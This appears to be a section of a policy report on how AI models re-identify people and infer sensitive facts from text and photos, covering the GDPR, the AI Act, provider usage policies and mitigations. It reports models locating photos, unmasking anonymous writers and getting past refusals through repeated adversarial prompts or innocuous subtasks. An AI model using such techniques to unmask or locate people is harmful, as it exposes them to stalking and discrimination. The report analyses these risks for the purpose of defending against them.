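Suppose a public forum for concert-goers is closing, and its owner wants to publish ten years of posts. The owner replaces usernames with random codes, deletes email addresses and runs a masking tool over the text. The archive includes the masked comment from the Whitby writer who left a gig because of the strobes. The posts relate to the people who wrote them, as the shareholders' comments did, so whether they are anonymous depends on whether anyone can identify the writers.

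The archive fails the isolation criterion because it groups all of each user's posts under one code, and almost no two people write the same posts.

It probably fails on linkage too. Old copies of the forum may survive online, so a reader could search for a sentence and find the original username. Even without those copies, a model could compare the posts with accounts on other sites, as Lermen and colleagues did with LinkedIn and Hacker News.

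The Whitby comment also creates a problem under the inference criterion. A reader can infer that the writer has epilepsy, which could affect the writer's job or insurance. The inference relies on the comment, because general knowledge wouldn't suggest that this person has epilepsy. The inference is specific if the reader can work out who the writer is, as the friend who drove to the gig could. A finding that many concert-goers dislike strobes wouldn't count, because it would be about a population.

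The contextual approach doesn't help if the owner publishes the archive, because the writers' friends and employers, and anyone with a chatbot, could then read it. If some writers are identifiable, the owner must either handle their posts separately or treat the whole archive as personal data.

Giving the archive only to a research institute would reduce the risk. In one of the EDPB's examples, an institute keeps a table of medical data secure, and its staff can't identify patients because they don't know who is in the table. Forum posts are harder to protect because they contain clues to who wrote them and the staff can search the web. The archive would probably still be personal data for the institute, which could study it but would have to follow the GDPR.

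Deleting the codes would make it harder for a reader to combine one person's posts, but the Whitby comment reveals both the town and the condition on its own. Monthly counts of posts on each topic would normally pass all three criteria if each count covered enough people, but they would be of little use to a researcher studying what people wrote.

### When an inferred fact is sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to several kinds of personal data, including data about health, ethnic origin, religion, politics, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Organisations can use such data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent.

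In August 2022, the Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that this protection also covers inferred facts. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. They could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could often deduce the person's sexual orientation. The Court ruled that publishing such information counts as processing sensitive data, even though it doesn't state anyone's orientation.

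By that reasoning, the Whitby comment could count as health data, and so could an AI assistant's request to a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The inference doesn't have to be certain. In 2024 the Court treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though customers sometimes buy them for someone else.

It is less clear how weak an inference can be and still make data sensitive. A partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, while liking the "Britney Spears" page on Facebook is weak evidence. If every weak correlation counted, almost all personal data would become sensitive as models found more correlations. But a rule that covered only what a human could deduce would miss chest X-rays, from which a model can infer race but a radiologist can't.

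### The AI Act's ban on biometric inference

Since February 2025 the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that sort individuals by certain traits inferred from their biometric data. The traits are race, sexual orientation, sex life, politics, union membership, and religious or philosophical belief. Biometric data comes from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face.

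The ban would cover a camera system that guesses the religion of passers-by from their faces, but not a language model that guesses a writer's religion from the content of their posts, because that content isn't biometric data. It also doesn't cover guesses about health, age or sex. It has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

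The ban may not cover a system that infers race from X-rays, because an X-ray taken for diagnosis may not count as biometric data. Most inferences that models make from text, advertisements and location photos fall outside the ban, so the GDPR remains the main protection against them.

### How strict should the test be?

The argument for a strict test is that wrongly treating data as anonymous does more harm than wrongly treating it as personal. If an organisation publishes personal data as anonymous, the people in it lose their GDPR protections in practice, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. This mistake is more dangerous when re-identification is easy. An organisation that wrongly treats data as personal faces extra work, and some useful research may not happen.

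Critics argue that if almost no data can pass the test, organisations have little reason to anonymise. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata accepts the draft's legal reasoning but considers it too burdensome. An organisation may have to consider what rogue employees, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals could do, which is hard for a small company or hospital trust to assess. The draft also doesn't make clear how often to repeat the assessment or who is responsible once others have the data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains more generally that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

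digidata proposes that data should be presumed anonymous for particular recipients and purposes if an organisation uses recognised methods, tests the result and controls access. This would make the law much easier to follow, but recognised methods can fail against new models, as masking did against GPT-4.

The evidence supports a strict test for detailed text that anyone can download. The critics' case is stronger for simple tables kept in secure settings. Under the contextual approach, such tables can already count as anonymous, but only for organisations that can afford the analysis.

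### The dispute over the definition

In November 2025, while regulators were drafting the test, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would have changed the GDPR, the law behind the test, so that information isn't personal for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. Another would have added that information doesn't become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient has such means.

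The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that this went beyond codifying the SRB ruling. As PPC Land reports, they argued that the clause on later recipients contradicted the Court's finding that otherwise anonymous data can become personal when an organisation makes it available to someone who can identify the people it describes. The clause would matter more as models improve, because more recipients would be able to identify people.

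The member states' governments have sided with the regulators. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed to keep the present definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council also wants new wording to clarify when someone is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), so the negotiations could still affect the test.

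The Council can't negotiate with the European Parliament until Parliament agrees on its position, which it had not done by 22 October. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading Parliament's work on the package, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). Until the two institutions agree on a text, the existing definition and the SRB ruling continue to apply.

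## Rules for releasing data and deploying models

In April 2025, after OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models, ChatGPT users began uploading ordinary photos and asking where they were taken. In *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes first turning off ChatGPT's memory so that o3 would not also use his earlier conversations. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* reports that the older GPT-4o often gave the same correct answer, so the change was mainly in public awareness of the ability.

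OpenAI told the news site TechCrunch that the models' visual reasoning could help with accessibility, research and emergency response. It also said that it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and that it monitored for abuse. But its safety report on the two models did not specifically address finding locations, according to All Global News' *Reverse Location Search with ChatGPT*.

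OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still don't mention locating photos, and neither do the changelog entries for the October 2025 and October 2026 revisions. If OpenAI changed how its models respond, researchers were still able to use later models to locate photos. GPT-5 precisely located more of the DoxBench photos than o3 had.

### What the companies forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict spying on people, but their limits differ. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November. Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that the new version is based partly on surveillance misuse it had seen over the past year. The table compares OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

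| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people | No facial recognition databases without consent; no real-time biometric identification in public | No unmasking of anonymous or pseudonymous people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them | No use of personal data or biometrics without legally required consent |
| Locating people | No monitoring of private or sensitive information without authorisation | No tracking of people's location without consent, even from old data | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
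| Profiling people | No profiling without authorisation; no classifying of people by inferring sensitive attributes | No dossiers for harassment or surveillance; no selling of profiles without the person's agreement to further another forbidden use | No separate rule |
| Exceptions | Approved partners, case by case | Journalism, and checks that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection | Education, science, art, documentary work or substantial public benefit |

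Anthropic's rule on unmasking depends on what the user intends. A manager who pastes an anonymous review into Claude to identify and punish the reviewer breaks it, but someone who does so out of curiosity may not. OpenAI's rules depend more on authorisation, which makes them stricter as written. Read literally, its ban on inferring sensitive attributes could stop a hospital from testing whether a model can infer patients' illnesses from scrubbed notes.

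*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares five providers' terms as of November 2025 and finds similar uncertainty for security researchers, social scientists and psychologists. OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", which might cover some of the experiments that reveal these leaks.

Such rules matter only if the company notices violations. Google looks for them with automated systems and human reviewers, according to its help page on the policy. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many bans were for unmasking a person.

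### How often models refuse

OpenAI has published several measurements of refusals in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) covers requests to name a person in a photo and "ungrounded" questions, such as what job the person has, which usually can't be answered from a picture. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) tests requests for personal data made to a ChatGPT feature that searches many websites and writes a report. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate websites, adds harder cases.

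Each score is the share of responses that kept to OpenAI's rules:

| Test | Main result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Naming people in photos, ordinary prompts | o3: 100% | o1: 100% |
| Naming people in photos, adversarial prompts | o3: 95% | o1: 77% |
| Ungrounded questions, ordinary prompts | o3: 99% | o1: 95% |
| Ungrounded questions, adversarial prompts | o3: 92% | o1: 82% |
| Personal data, 55 hand-written prompts | Deep research: 96% | Without safeguards: 69% |
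| Personal data, 200 synthetic prompts | Deep research: 98% | Without safeguards: 78% |
| Personal data, difficult cases | ChatGPT agent: 93.2% | o3: 92.5% |

With the safeguards, deep research broke the rules about twice on the 55 hand-written prompts, compared with about 17 times for the version without them. Progress since then has been uneven. GPT-5's reasoning version scored slightly lower than o3 on personal data, according to OpenAI's system card. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor on difficult conversations, but warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable.

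A model with a good score can still reveal a name to someone who keeps trying. If each adversarial request to o3 had an independent 5% chance of producing a name, ten requests would produce at least one name about 40% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

A model that refuses to identify people from their faces can still make other inferences about them. o3 scored 100% for refusing ordinary requests to name people, yet it gave a usable address for 81% of the DoxBench photos. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of over half of the anonymous peer reviews in Desai and colleagues' largest test.

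### Why refusals have limits

A journalist checking where a war video was filmed, a relative looking for a missing person and a stalker may all ask a model to locate the same kind of scene. A bank's fraud team and a blackmailer may both want to know whether two accounts belong to one person. The model usually can't verify why someone is asking. Refusing everyone would deprive the journalist and the relative of a useful tool, but if the model accepts whatever reason the user gives, the stalker can get the location by lying.

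Some risky requests also look trivial. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's deep research finding the name of someone's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name before resetting a password, though few people would call it private.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block identification attacks, because harmless-looking subtasks can add up to one.

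Anyone can also run an open-weight model without the provider's controls. Open models were among the best at identifying Wen and Li's interviewees, though DeepSeek was much worse than Claude at identifying peer reviewers. Refusals by the leading closed models could therefore delay some attacks until open models catch up.

Refusals probably work best against people who act on impulse with whatever chatbot they already use. Monitoring can catch patterns that don't show in a single request, such as one account looking up hundreds of people, but it requires the provider to keep records of what users ask. According to Mireshghallah and Li, in 2025 Anthropic kept conversations for up to two years if its safety classifiers had flagged them.

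### Testing data before release and again later

Lermen and colleagues suggest that organisations check whether AI agents could identify people in a dataset before publishing it, because release is irreversible. The publisher often has an advantage over outside researchers because it knows the right names and can count the correct and incorrect guesses.

The computing needed for testing can be cheap. At the price Li paid, under 50 cents a transcript, Anthropic could have tested all 1,250 of its Interviewer transcripts for less than $625. Checking the results and rewriting or withholding risky records would probably cost more. A publisher with sensitive data also needs a local model or a suitable contract, because sending the records to an outside company would disclose them.

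Failing to identify anyone in a small sample is weak evidence that a dataset is safe. If a model identifies nobody in a random sample of 300 records, the true identification rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 people in a dataset of 100,000.

The main objection is that the test measures only what today's models can infer, while nobody can recall a published file. Repeating the test with newer models can't undo the release, but the publisher can use the results to decide when to stop distributing the data, warn the people in it and hold back the next batch. Repeating the test is much more useful if the publisher can still cut off access to the data.

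### Controlled access in place of publication

Hospitals, universities and companies can keep data on their own systems and let approved researchers work on it there. If a newer model identifies people in the data, the holder can close access or remove the risky records. Research funders and journals could encourage controlled access by accepting it as an alternative to publishing the data.

Vetting applicants and running secure computers cost money and slow research down. When researchers keep data entirely private, as Staab and colleagues did with the Reddit profiles in their study, other groups have to rely on synthetic substitutes. Lermen and colleagues also withheld their processed datasets and matching code, which makes their results harder to check.

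The main objection to controlled access is that it favours established institutions. An independent researcher or journalist may be refused access, and an organisation with something to hide can choose who examines its data. An independent panel could decide on applications instead, though this would cost more. Even then, controlled access suits medical notes and interviews better than forums, where people write posts for others to read.

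### Platform limits on bulk collection

A forum can keep its posts public and still make them harder to collect in bulk. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms detect automated scraping, restrict bulk exports and limit how quickly programs can request user data.

The LinkedIn experiment used a pool of 89,000 Hacker News accounts. If a site limited each login to reading 1,000 accounts a day, collecting that many would take one login 89 days. An attacker with 100 logins could do it in one day, so the site would also have to detect coordinated logins.

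Such limits can hinder archives, search engines and researchers who study public debate. They can also give a platform more control over who may examine its conduct. Exemptions for approved researchers would help, but someone would again have to decide whom to approve.

The main objection to limiting bulk access is that an attacker with a single target doesn't need it. A web agent can search for that person, and Claude can sometimes name a writer from a single text. Limits also do nothing about copies others have already made, including those in models' training data. They do more to stop someone unmasking a whole forum than to protect one person from a stalker.

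### Testing assistants for what a reader could infer

Developers can easily check whether an assistant states a user's secrets. They could also have another model guess what each message reveals, as InferPriv did, to catch leaks that the first check misses. Companies that buy assistants could ask for the results of both checks.

Computing again costs less than the human work of writing realistic users and errands, deciding which facts are private, and checking that the simulated reader behaves like a real recipient.

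Developers also have little research to build on. In Mireshghallah and Li's survey of AI privacy papers, 5.8% covered indirect inference and only about 2% covered leaks through agents and the gathering of scattered public facts. The survey ends in 2025, so it misses many of the experiments on assistants.

The main objection is that a test that penalised every correct guess would reward an assistant for never asking a hotel for a fridge, even though some users would happily let the hotel guess from that request that they have diabetes. A good test therefore has to account for who learns the fact and why, as well as whether they could infer it.

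### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its setting. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the kind of information, the setting, the recipient and the terms on which people share it.

A patient with epilepsy expects a doctor to tell a specialist about the condition, in confidence and for treatment. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the same fact reaches the wrong recipient on the wrong terms. The theory also explains how a dossier can violate someone's privacy even if every item in it was public. People may have shared each item appropriately without expecting anyone to combine them.

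Inference is harder to judge because the person never shared the inferred fact. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her email her manager about sick leave. The model can infer something about her health, her role and her relationship with the manager. Using those inferences to make the email more tactful fits her reason for asking, but passing them to an advertiser does not.

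The theory gives less guidance where norms haven't settled, as with AI agents. If companies establish a practice first, people may come to expect it even if they never wanted it.

### What users accept

Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's ChatGPT history and shows what a model could infer from it. Eighteen regular users in the United States rated 215 inferences about themselves in total. Each participant chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the tool added others that it classified as sensitive.

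Participants were more curious than upset, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (an average of 1.74) than with intrusive ones they had expected (3.17). One participant responded, "Oh, my God, it knows," when the tool suggested that she might be socially isolated.

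Wang, Taft and colleagues found that people are poor at predicting what a model can infer, which makes advance consent less meaningful. Someone who agrees to "personalisation" may not know what they are accepting.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, and for what:

| Use | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
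| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Participants tended to see the platform as a company they had chosen to deal with. Even the nine with the strongest privacy concerns gave its use of inferences an average rating of 3.56. Some of this comfort may be resignation, since one participant spoke of having "signed away that violation".

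The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI. Each recipient was paired with a particular use, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people objected to advertisers having the inferences or to the inferences being used for advertising. Participants judged inferences from their own chats, which is weak evidence of how they would feel if a stranger profiled them from their posts.

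### Personalisation or profiling

An inference can be correct and still unwelcome. Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate, but they didn't think 23 of those were useful for the system to know. Other inferences rested on a wrong assumption about why someone had typed something. For example, one participant had brainstormed for a course, and the tool recorded an interest in acting.

One test based on contextual integrity is whether a use serves the purpose for which the person shared the original information. If someone with diabetes asks for dinner ideas, personalising the answer with a low-sugar recipe serves that purpose. Profiling the person by adding them to a list of likely diabetics for an insurer does not, even though both uses rely on the same inference.

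Other cases are less clear. OpenAI has introduced ads based on the content of conversations, so what users typed for another purpose is also used for advertising. The low ratings for advertising suggest that many people would consider this closer to profiling. Feedback buttons raise a similar problem, because someone who clicks one usually means only to rate an answer. Mireshghallah and Li found in 2025 that clicking thumbs up or down let OpenAI train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training.

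Monteiro and colleagues propose letting users see the evidence for each inference, then correct the inference, restrict it or let it expire. Users would also approve each new recipient and purpose. The researchers acknowledge that constant permission requests could overwhelm users. Discarding inferences by default when a task ends would require fewer decisions, but the assistant would remember less that might be useful later.

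These controls help only the assistant's own users. A stranger could paste the Whitby writer's comment into a chatbot and tell the writer's employer about the likely epilepsy. The writer may not have an account with that chatbot, and no settings page would show them the inference or let them reject it.
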